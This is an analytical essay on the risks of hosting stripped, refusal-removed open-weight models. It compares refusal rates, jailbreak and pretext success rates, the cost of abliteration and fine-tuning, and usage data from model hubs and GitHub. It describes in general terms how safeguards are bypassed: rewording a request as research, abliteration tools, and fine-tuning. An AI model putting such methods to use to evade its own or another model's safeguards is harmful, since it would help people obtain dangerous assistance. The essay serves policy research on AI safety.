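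A defender of the first premise could reply that post-training only brings out abilities the base model already had. An and colleagues argue something similar about instruction following, and it may be partly true of hacking too. But someone looking for a substitute cares about what he can actually get the model to do. In a long task, even a small error rate can make failure likely. If a job takes 100 steps and every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes fewer than 1%. Real tasks are easier than this because a model can notice a mistake and go back, but Z.ai's training includes practice at noticing mistakes.

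He could also post-train a public base model himself. A modest amount of fine-tuning on sample conversations turns a base model into a passable chat model. Reproducing Z.ai's training would take far more, including a large collection of workspaces and graders and the means to train a model of 753 billion weights. Such training may become easier as AI agents do more of the work. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can post-train small base models, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7. For now, a person is unlikely to take it on just because a download has disappeared.

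### Which harms a base model can serve

A base model is a near substitute for a stripped variant when the harmful product is a short text in a familiar style. Racist abuse, crude propaganda and fake product reviews are common on the web, and a base model given a few samples will readily produce more. The user can quickly see which outputs are usable and discard the rest. The fraction of the harm that people could still do with a substitute, r, is probably close to 1 for those who want this kind of material and know how to use a base model.

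Fraudulent messages are a harder case. A base model can imitate a bank's letter to its customers, but a scammer who wants to adapt the letter to each victim, or carry on a conversation with those who reply, needs a model that follows instructions. The scammer could do some of this by hand, but the time this takes would limit how many people he can reach.

A base model may have learned the same dangerous chemistry as the finished version, but how much a user can get from it depends on their expertise. A trained chemist can write a suitable document for the model to continue, recognise a wrong step in the continuation and try again. A beginner can't tell a sound procedure from a plausible invention, and is also the most likely to need follow-up questions answered. The base model is therefore least adequate as a substitute for a stripped model when the user is a beginner, who is also the least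 able to strip a model themselves.

The encouragement that worried Hunter, the NCITE scientist, also depends largely on post-training. A base model can continue a friendly conversation, but it may switch to another voice or write the user's lines, so an isolated person who downloaded it out of curiosity is unlikely to confide in it.

A base model is hardly a substitute for a stripped variant on long technical tasks done by an agent, such as breaking into software. A base model of GLM-5.3's size also needs the same data-centre hardware as the finished model. Someone who lost access to a stripped GLM-5.3 would do much better with the official release than with a base model, because the official release has the same skills as the stripped one, as long as it didn't refuse the work.

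## How much do official releases refuse in the first place?

A stripped variant adds only the answers that the official release withholds. In tests, official releases have refused from none to more than 90% of requests. The results vary largely because the testers asked for different things in different ways.

### Mixed harmful requests

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* makes the broadest comparison. Sokhansanj found the 8,608 repositories by searching Hugging Face for words that suggest missing safeguards, then tested 20 modified models chosen to represent them. The test prompts asked for things like election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways to evade regulations. On average, unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and modified models with 80.0%. Compliance rose for prompts that could lead to fraud, psychological manipulation, physical harm or social disorder. Model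 size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as models with 70 billion.

The unmodified models complied with about a quarter as many requests as the modified ones (19.2% versus 80.0%). The modified models still failed to comply with one request in five, so a person who downloads an "uncensored" model may get some refusals.

Some of the 8,608 repositories may not hold stripped variants, because the search terms included "roleplay", which also describes models made for interactive fiction. This affects the repository count more than the compliance test. A bigger problem is that an average over many prompts gives a misleading leaflet the same weight as instructions for a violent crime, so two models with the same compliance rate could differ greatly in how much harm they make possible.

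The choice of prompts can also change the result for a single model. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists scores from HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford on which 1 is the safest possible score. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests, a short list of plainly harmful prompts, but only 0.47 on HarmBench, a larger collection. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.99 and 0.66 on the same two tests. R1's HarmBench score suggests that the official release already complies with many harmful requests, so stripping it would add less than its SimpleSafetyTests score alone implies.

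Closed models don't always refuse more, either. On HarmBench, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40. An ordinary commercial chatbot may be another substitute for a stripped variant if the user doesn't mind a company seeing the conversation.

### How the stated purpose changes the answer

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps online platforms counter terrorist activity, examined the effect of wording more directly. In its July 2026 pilot, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had identified. Each prompt was a single question, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal.

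The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they objected to the request or warned about it but still supplied the content. Kissane and colleagues tested base models by checking only for an opening phrase such as "I cannot", a method that would count many of the replies in that 15% as refusals.

The testers put each request in three ways, keeping the technical content the same: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a question from a researcher. Compliance was 17% when the user announced a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. Many of the refusals therefore depended on what users said about themselves, which the model could not check.

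Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask. If so, a stripped variant adds the most help on notorious subjects such as explosives, and much less on the routine work of running a violent group.

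Two of the 27 models were stripped builds, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The averages of 17% and 42% appear to include them, so they slightly overstate how often the other models complied. If every model received the same number of prompts, and the stripped builds complied equally often whatever the stated purpose, the other 25 complied with about 11% of openly harmful requests and 38% of requests framed as research.

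Tech Against Terrorism describes its compliance figures as lower bounds, since real users rephrase their requests and keep trying. The pilot therefore probably overstates what stripping adds, because persistent users could get the official releases to comply more often, while the two stripped builds already complied almost every time.

Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest. The better an official release refuses, the more its stripped copy adds to it, which is awkward for careful developers of open-weight models. A hub that removed only the stripped variants of permissive models would be removing the ones that matter least.

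### Does GLM-5.2 refuse anything?

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which involve knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. TechCrunch covered the evaluation, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* repeated TechCrunch's account. Readers could easily take the finding to mean that GLM-5.2 never refuses any request.

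Tests by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, contradict that reading. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so it tested what any other downloader would get. It first gave the model 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten tasks, with no stated criminal purpose, that involved building working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model could exchange up to 300 messages on each task, and it never refused.

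SaferAI's result probably belongs with the ten tasks. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark, which suggests the benchmark was meant to measure skill rather than willingness. GLM-5.2 therefore refuses when a user states bad intentions, but it will do much the same work for a user who doesn't.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It also ran the US models with their developers' extra filters on, so part of the gap comes from protections that a downloaded model can't have.

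The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar weakness. The British and American institutes tested the model before Moonshot published its weights in July 2026, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits.

Developers have a reason to allow this kind of work. Security teams write exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, and a model that refused every such task would be less useful to them. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against a breach. But an attacker can present the same technical task without mentioning their purpose, so a stripped GLM-5.2 gives them almost nothing beyond what the official one does.

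### GLM-5.3 after two weeks of strengthening

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Anthropic's tests show some of the resulting protection. The official release refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests and declined when asked outright to attack a critical system.

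Anthropic's researchers nonetheless concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Vonk gives the results for three techniques, each of which Anthropic tried 50 times: a changed pretext worked in 64% of runs, a technique that requires more control over the model than Claude's public interface allows worked in 92%, and abliteration worked in all 50.

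The 100% is therefore the rate for a stripped variant, and only the 64% and 92% are rates for the official release. With 50 runs, the true rate for the changed pretext (64%) could plausibly be between a half and three-quarters. The gap between 92% and 100% is four runs, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in nine if the two methods worked equally well. All the runs took place in a simulated world, so the rates might differ for other kinds of attack.

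Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that fears about open-weight models are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. Anthropic's interest might have influenced which scenario it chose and how strongly it worded the result. Its phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is hard to reconcile with a model that refuses more than nine in ten plainly harmful requests, unless a safeguard must withstand a determined user to count as meaningful.

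The numbers are more credible than the wording. Anthropic's own tests produced the high refusal rate, which counts in Z.ai's favour, and CAISI had already found the same sensitivity to how a user presents a task when it studied GLM-5.2. CAISI isn't disinterested either, because it belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead in AI, but it doesn't sell a rival model.

Anthropic used its results to compare GLM-5.3 with Claude, which refused when the researchers tried the changed pretext on it. A hub deciding whether to host a stripped GLM-5.3 needs to compare it with the official version. The weaker the official safeguards are, the less difference removing them can make. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports concern about releasing GLM-5.3's weights more than about hosting its stripped variants.

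### What the compliance rates imply for r

These tests give a rough idea of r, the fraction of the harm that people could still do after losing the stripped variant. If people fall back on the official release, its answers are as useful as the stripped variant's, and harm is proportional to the number of requests answered, then r is the official release's compliance rate divided by the stripped variant's.

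| Models and type of request | Official release complied | Stripped variant complied | Rough r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj's sample, mixed harmful requests | 19.2% | 80.0% | 0.24 |
| Terrorism pilot, harmful purpose stated | 17% | 89% and 100% | 0.17 to 0.19 |
| Terrorism pilot, research purpose stated | 42% | 89% and 100% | 0.42 to 0.47 |
| GLM-5.3, clearly harmful requests | Under 10% | 88% to 98% | About 0.1 or less |
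| GLM-5.3, changed pretext | 64% | 100% | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.2, exploit tasks with no stated crime | 100% | Not tested | About 1 |

The estimates range from about 0.1 to about 1, and they rise as the user gets better at presenting the request. Hosting a stripped copy could matter a good deal for someone who types exactly what he wants to do, because the official release is a poor substitute. If he knows how to present the same task as legitimate work, the official release already gives him much of what the stripped copy offers.

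Most of these figures come from single attempts, and repeated attempts would raise r. If a model complied at random with 19.2% of requests, at least one of five attempts at the same request would succeed about 66% of the time. The true gain is smaller because a model that has refused a request once will often refuse it again.

Someone who loses a stripped copy of a strict model can also switch to a different model whose official release is more permissive, which may be good enough for the job. GLM-5.2 is such a release for exploit work, but it needs data-centre hardware, so a person with only a laptop would have to rent computing power or use a service that runs the model.

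Other considerations lower r. People who get around a refusal may receive a worse answer. CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and found that even the most effective tended to make its answers to malicious hacking requests less detailed. Stripping can also damage a model, so the stripped variant's answers aren't always better, but its users don't have to disguise their questions.

Official releases may also comply less often than average with the most dangerous requests. In the terrorism pilot, explosives drew far more refusals than operational security did. If developers concentrate their safeguards on the deadliest subjects, a would-be bomber will find the official release a worse substitute for a stripped model than its average compliance rate implies.

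### What a stripped copy still adds

In the table, rewording counts as effortless, but people have to know that it might work. A novice who gets a flat refusal may take it as final and not think to try again with a different reason for asking. A stripped variant answers his original question on the first attempt.

Users can, however, share prompts that get around refusals. The developer of a closed model can block such a prompt once it becomes known, but the developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that users have already downloaded, so a prompt that works on the official release keeps working on those copies. The advantage of a stripped variant may therefore shrink as these prompts spread.

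Reliability matters more for long jobs than for single questions. A user who gets a refusal in a conversation can rephrase and carry on, but one who leaves an agent running overnight may lose the night's work to a refusal and may not know which step provoked it. A stripped variant removes most of this uncertainty. However, the official GLM-5.2 worked through all ten exploit tasks without refusing, so there were no refusals for stripping to remove.

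A stripped variant offers no privacy advantage over an official open-weight release, since both run on the user's own machine. It is more private than a commercial chatbot, but so is any other model a person downloads.

A pretext also limits what the user can tell the model. A man who claims to be a researcher can't describe the person he wants to hurt, admit that he is losing his nerve or ask whether his plan is a good one. If he drops the pretence, he will probably be refused, since the models in the pilot mostly refused openly hostile users. He can tell a stripped variant all of this and get advice suited to his real situation.

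A user may also get encouragement from a stripped model, which was what worried Hunter, the NCITE scientist. An official release may provide the technical content of an answer, but it will often attach a warning, and it is likely to object when someone announces a violent plan. No test described here measured whether such objections change what people do. If they sometimes do, an official release is a poor substitute for a stripped model in the cases Hunter had in mind, where the user is isolated, says what he intends and doesn't try to disguise it.

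## How hard is it to strip a model yourself?

Removing a small model's refusals can take only minutes, but a person first has to know that stripping is possible and have a computer powerful enough to do it. They then need a computer that can run the result and a way to tell whether it works. Someone who gets stuck at any point ends up with no stripped variant, so all four requirements affect q, the give-up share.

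### What a person has to know

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that stripping a model used to take a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab, but that anyone with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Weidmann's tool needs only two lines of instructions. Alice does safety testing for AI developers, so it may profit from alarm, but the tool is public and anyone can check how easy it is to use.

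The two lines work only on a computer that already has the right software. A beginner has to install it, choose a model that their computer can hold, download several gigabytes and make sense of any error messages. A programmer might finish in fifteen minutes, while a beginner could spend an evening on it and still have nothing that runs.

He also has to find out that the tool exists. NPR reports that Alice's researchers found a user of a cybercrime forum asking how to get around a model's safeguards so that he could use it for scam calls. Another user recommended Weidmann's tool. The would-be scammer had a motive and was looking for a method, but he hadn't heard of the tool until then. He learned of it from a single reply, so people who ask around may not stay unaware of it for long. But the reply could just as easily have pointed him to a model that had already been stripped, and then he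 would have needed to install only a program to run it.

### Time and money by model size

For larger models, researchers usually measure the computing needed in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the graphics processors that run AI models in data centres. Anyone can rent these processors.

In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat to stop it refusing harmful requests. They used a single graphics processor and spent less than $200. The model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

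Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, on their attempt to strip GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights. That is the only measured price, and it is nearly four times the figure of about $1,200 that Vonk gives in the summary of his article. Vonk's figure comes from a footnote in which Fasano and colleagues estimated that a team that had done such work before would need about 600 GPU-hours. Both prices assume $2 per GPU-hour, which covers renting the processors but not paying the people who use them.

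Size alone doesn't protect a model. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tried one standard form of abliteration on 24 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and about a trillion weights. They work for Cracken AI, which wanted a model for authorised hacking tests. The whole experiment took about 600 GPU-hours, which would average $50 per model at $2 per GPU-hour. Refusals fell by 39 percentage points in one model with 8 billion weights, but by 1 point in a model from the same family with 14 billion.

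The largest of the 24 was Moonshot's Kimi K2. Hadetskyi and colleagues tried to remove its refusals on cybersecurity and keep the others. On their own test questions, its refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. It still refused all requests for explicit content and between 44% and 88% of those on other subjects. On questions taken from public tests the change was smaller, with cybercrime refusals falling from 88% to 51%. Someone who wanted to remove every refusal would not need to be so selective. Hadetskyi and colleagues mention existing public variants of K2 that refuse at most 20% of requests on any subject.

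Across all 24 models, cybercrime refusals fell by only 15.5 points on average, and a few models hardly changed. A fixed recipe therefore often fails, so a person using one may need several attempts or a tool that adapts to each model. Hadetskyi and colleagues say such tools can strip even the models that resisted the fixed recipe, though only by removing refusals on every subject. They consider that a drawback, but it is the goal for someone who wants a model that never refuses.

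| Model | Weights | Reported cost of stripping | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | Few enough for a laptop | As little as a few minutes | NPR |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | Under $200 | Lermen and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | About $4,400, or an estimated $1,200 for an experienced team | Fasano and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | Not given separately; 600 GPU-hours for all 24 models | Hadetskyi and colleagues |

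### Large models cost more to run than to strip

GLM-5.3 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the German site KIberblick, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum and calls the hardware barrier brutal. That figure works out at just over two bits per weight, so it must refer to a heavily compressed copy, which is still far too big for an ordinary laptop.

Most people who want to use GLM-5.3 would therefore have to rent hardware. Hadetskyi and colleagues used a machine with eight GPUs and 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to hold GLM-5.3 at one byte per weight. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting such a machine costs $16 an hour, or about $11,500 for a month of continuous use. Anthropic estimates that stripping the model would cost $1,200, about the same as three days' rental. A criminal group that can afford to run GLM-5.3 for months can also afford to strip it,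 and a hosted copy would save the group only a small part of its budget.

The saving is larger for someone who rents the machine for ten hours a week. He pays $160 a week, so $1,200 is almost two months' rent. But setting up a large model on a rented server takes a fair amount of skill, and someone who can do it has less to learn before he can strip one. He may also find a ready-made copy, since Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

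Stripping a model with 8 billion weights costs little more than the electricity, and a compressed copy fits on a laptop and costs almost nothing to run. However, a laptop that can run the compressed 4-gigabyte copy may not have enough memory to alter the 16-gigabyte original. A ready-made copy avoids that problem. It also removes the need for the knowledge and effort that stripping takes, which beginners are the most likely to lack.

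Hosting therefore expands access most for models that fit on ordinary machines. In the formula for harm prevented, these models probably have many users (a large n) and a fairly high q. But they are less capable than GLM-5.3, so each user can probably do less harm with one (a lower h). A hub that removed only the largest stripped variants would remove the most dangerous files, but many of their users could replace them.

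### What stripping does to a model's quality

A stripped model is less useful if stripping has damaged it. Fasano and colleagues found no drop in GLM-5.3's performance on science questions. Hadetskyi and colleagues tested their 24 models on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to virology. The worst-affected model lost 2.8 percentage points, and none of the others changed by more than 0.6.

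Other tests have found more damage. One popular stripped variant with 27 billion weights lost less than a point on MMLU but about six or seven points on TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Arditi and colleagues had also seen TruthfulQA scores fall after abliteration.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for changes that exams would not detect. It compared two official models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, with a ready-made abliterated copy of each. Each model was given the same analysts' reports and predicted whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The test covered 18 weeks of data, with five predictions per share per week from each model, for a total of 21,600. Whether a share rises or falls in a given week is close to random, so a consistent difference between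 an official model and its stripped copy reflects inclination rather than skill. The official models never refused the task, so fewer refusals could not explain such a difference.

The stripped copies were more optimistic than the official models, predicting a rise more often by 12.2 percentage points for Google's model and 7.4 for Alibaba's. When they had to argue against their own predictions, they used fewer words that expressed uncertainty. Their stated confidence fell very slightly for Google's model and rose by about 11 points for Alibaba's. The same maker produced both copies, so some of these effects may come from that maker's methods and not from abliteration in general.

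These results don't contradict Anthropic's. A model that learned the answer to a science question before stripping will usually still give it afterwards. Fafuła's task had no answer that the models could have known, so any bias in their judgement showed up in the predictions. A person who wants a fact from a stripped model probably loses little, but one who asks whether his plan will work may get too hopeful an answer. That would make the model's advice worse and possibly more encouraging, which was Hunter's concern. However, predictions about share prices are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a plan for violence.

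Science exams are also weak evidence of how well a model handles long tasks such as breaking into a program, where small errors add up. For someone who wants GLM-5.3 for its hacking skills, the exam result is reassuring but not conclusive.

### Finding out whether it worked

Someone who strips a model himself has to check the result, which can easily take longer than the stripping. Reading the answers to 100 test requests at half a minute each takes 50 minutes. If the model still refuses too often or now produces nonsense, he has to try again and repeat the test.

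A handful of test questions isn't enough to show that the stripping worked. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that their stripped models complied less the more a request differed from the examples used to strip them. A person could get answers to three test questions, conclude that the job was done, and later get a refusal on another subject. Even Anthropic's stripped GLM-5.3 refused some clearly harmful requests.

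Judging the quality of the answers is harder still, and a beginner usually lacks the knowledge to do it. If the answers are poor, he also can't tell whether the original model was weak, the stripping damaged it, or he set up the program wrongly. Researchers compare the original and stripped models on standard tests, but a beginner is unlikely to know about these tests or how to run them.

With a ready-made copy, someone else may already have done this work. The maker can discard the failed attempts and upload the one that worked, and early users can report faults before a beginner downloads it. The beginner then avoids the setup, the minutes of stripping, the repeated attempts and most of the checking. Avoiding the checking probably helps him most, because he lacks the skill to do it. A programmer who could do all of this in an afternoon saves only that time, while a beginner may get a model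 he could not have made himself.

This depends on whether someone has tested the copy, and Fafuła's experience suggests that people shouldn't assume so. One of his ready-made variants came with an outdated template, the file that arranges a user's words into the form a model expects, and it garbled the model's instructions. The model still produced predictions that looked usable, and Fafuła discovered the fault only by comparing, piece by piece, what each version had received. He discarded the whole run and started again with the official template. An ordinary user would probably have noticed nothing, or just thought the model wasn't very capable.

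### If the knowledge is missing

So far the dangerous knowledge has been in the model, and stripping has only made it available. Developers could instead try to keep that knowledge out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch on text with hazardous biology removed.

O'Brien and colleagues began with a list of keywords. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two of them, which came to about 8% of the pretraining text. In another version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a small trained classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They compared the resulting models, which had 6.9 billion weights each, with a model of the same design trained on unfiltered text.

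The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the options were never shown side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not drop noticeably.

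O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of the kind of biology text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text. The same text had no effect on the filtered models.

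Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a lot by the standards of this research, but it took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. Anthropic spent about 60 times as much stripping GLM-5.3. The experiment shows that filtering holds up far better than earlier defences, but not that it would stop a well-funded group with a good collection of texts.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage needs the model less. However, a beginner may still want help understanding the passage,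 and a filtered model might provide it.

Filtering may work less well against hacking than against biological weapons, because hacking depends heavily on general programming and debugging skills, which developers want their models to have. Making a biological weapon depends partly on specific facts that appear in a limited number of documents. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only what their models knew about biology, not what someone could do with them.

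When filtering works, it reduces the harm someone can do with a stripped variant, whether they download it or make it themselves, so a hub prevents less harm by removing the file. But filtering can't change models that are already public, and stripped copies of those will remain useful until newer models are much more capable.

### If only experts can remove the refusals

Developers could also leave the knowledge in and make the refusals harder to remove. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that the type of safety training was a better predictor than model size of how much abliteration changed a model, so developers have some control over this. They also cite Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025), who trained models to give longer refusals and found that abliteration then worked much less well. Such a defence may still fail against fine-tuning, which a person who wants the refusals gone could use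 instead.

If a developer did make a model much harder to strip, hosting stripped copies would matter more, as long as someone could still strip it. The knowledge would still be in the weights, and one expert could remove the refusals and upload the result for everyone. If 1,000 people want a stripped copy and 600 of them can make one, taking down every hosted copy leaves 400 without. If only five can make one, it leaves 995 without, provided those five don't share their copies some other way.

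Hosting therefore matters most for models that are difficult but possible to strip. Automated tools have made today's small models easy to strip for anyone with some technical skill, so ready-made copies mostly help people without it. If a developer made refusals harder to remove, many competent programmers would also depend on ready-made copies. The stronger safeguards would then protect the public only while hubs kept stripped copies off their sites, which would give hubs more reason to act.

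## What does a hub make easier than doing it yourself?

A beginner who downloads a ready-made copy from any source avoids the stripping and most of the checking. A hub also helps them find the file, offers a version that fits their computer and lets them load it without handling the weights. In September 2026, 10a Labs published the fullest attempt so far to measure how much these services matter. The lab traced stripped models uploaded to Hugging Face through to their use in applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code.

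### From upload to application

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest missing safeguards and 12 that suggest them only in context, including some in Chinese and Japanese. It also reviewed everything that 15 prolific makers published. The search found 17,727 repositories, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into original stripped models, repackaged copies, merges of several models, harmful datasets and false hits. About 30% were false hits. The rest included 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 per original, all uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026.

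Stripping and repackaging are mostly the work of different people. At least 1,055 accounts had published original stripped models and at least 1,011 had published repackaged copies, but only 24% of the accounts that published originals also repackaged. Most of them (61%) had published only one model. Repackaging was far more concentrated. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, though one has since disappeared from the site. The largest produced 36%, using a partly automated process, and takes requests from the public in a forum with roughly 3,000 discussions. The owner of the third-largest claims to belong to the largest account's team, so one team may have produced 40% of the copies.

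A hub lets one person strip a model, another convert it, and a third run it on a laptop, without needing to know each other. 10a Labs saw no sign that the people who strip models coordinate with those who repackage them.

To study how stripped models are used, 10a Labs searched GitHub for their names and related phrases. It kept 1,643 applications that use a stripped model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Most of the applications are obscure. GitHub users can star a project to show interest, and the applications averaged about seven stars each.

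GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous and none as harmless. 10a Labs acknowledges that no human checked the classifications and that it didn't measure the error rate.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower share, 6%, in 2025. Two security specialists spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub repositories, found 229 applications that used uncensored models, and judged 14 of them malicious. All 14 were for explicit role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The two studies covered different periods and defined "malicious" differently, so neither figure refutes the other. But the 25% is better read as the share that GPT-5 flagged as suspicious than as a measure of crime.

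### More models, or easier access?

Makers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before Weidmann's automated stripping tool came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Developers created about 30 applications using stripped models a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. That growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before the tool's release, which suggests that a shortage of stripped models had not been holding developers back.

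10a Labs attributes the acceleration to Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama has its own registry of ready-made models, and a single command downloads and starts one. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their descriptions and 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

By mid-2025, makers had published about 1,600 originals, at 89 a month. A developer needs only one that works, so an easier way to load it would probably help him more than another thousand models. 10a Labs also found that heavy repackaging did not guarantee heavy use. One maker's 192 originals had led to about 1,800 repackaged copies, yet they appeared in only 109 applications. A family of stripped models that Ollama's registry offers by default appeared in 499.

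The 109 applications, however, had 4,264 stars between them, more than a third of the total for all 1,643 and more than the applications built on any other identified group of models. If stars even roughly reflect the number of users, more developers chose the family with the default place in the registry, but their applications did not necessarily have more users.

### What else could explain the growth

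A surge in supply after November 2025 can't have caused growth that began that summer, but the timing doesn't show that Ollama caused the growth either. 10a Labs says the growth coincided with the "maturation" of Ollama's distribution but gives no measure of it.

An independent measure doesn't show a surge in Ollama use in mid-2025. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Ollama in the Wild*) scanned the internet daily for a year to count Ollama servers that outsiders could reach. The number of servers peaked at 16,821 in April 2025, fell by 32% by July and recovered towards the end of the year. Over the year, the number of distinct models on these servers rose from 1,797 to 5,643. The scan couldn't detect Ollama running privately on an ordinary laptop, so the dip is only weak evidence against 10a Labs' explanation.

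Better models could also have caused the growth, since developers may have built more applications once small models were good enough to build on. Alibaba released its Qwen3 family in April 2025, shortly before the number of applications began to rise sharply. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 mainstream open-weight models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July. Makers of stripped variants had already turned to Chinese models by then. 10a Labs found that variants of Chinese models rose from 1% of new uploads in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025.

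Or the use of stripped models may simply have grown along with the use of AI models in general. Lambert and Brand found that cumulative downloads of the models they track rose sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. The monthly number of new applications using stripped models rose five- or sixfold between mid-2024 and late 2025. These are different quantities over different periods, but their similar growth suggests that the increase in applications using stripped models may need no special explanation. AI coding assistants were also making it quicker to write applications of every kind. A better test would be whether stripped models' share of all applications built on open-weight models had grown, but 10a Labs doesn't report this.

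Errors by the classifier are less likely to explain the timing. If GPT-5 wrongly included the same proportion of applications every month, the totals would be too high, but the acceleration would still appear in the same months. GPT-5 also agreed with a human on 299 of 300 answers in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* when deciding whether a model had complied with a request. Whether a program's author has malicious aims is harder to judge, and people disagree about it too.

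The new tool may have increased supply less than these figures suggest. Makers who use it may label their uploads more consistently, in which case a keyword search would catch more of them. The average of 89 a month also covers nearly two years, so the rate just before the tool's release may have been higher. And the tool accounted for only 54% of the roughly 338 new originals a month in early 2026. Makers produced the other 155 or so by other methods or without naming the tool, and that is still well above 89.

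The gap between 43% and 14% is also hard to interpret because Ollama is both a program and a registry. A developer may mention Ollama only as the program that runs the model, and it can run files downloaded from Hugging Face. At least 43% of the descriptions mention neither Ollama nor Hugging Face.

10a Labs' data show that stripped models were already plentiful by mid-2025, so a shortage of them probably did not limit use. Easier loading may have driven the growth, but this is unproven. 10a Labs' application rates stop in late 2025, only a few weeks after the new tool came out. If the rate did not rise during 2026 despite the extra models, the case that access mattered more than supply would be much stronger.

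### What people have built with them

To study how criminals use uncensored models, Lin and colleagues first had to find the models. They collected 17,104 from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and the names of well-known models. They then linked each model to the models and datasets it came from. A model whose description doesn't mention refusals may still be derived from a stripped model, or have been trained on a collection of harmful answers. Using 2,436 models whose status was known, they trained a neural network to infer the status of the rest from their descriptions and these links. It classed 11,598 as uncensored.

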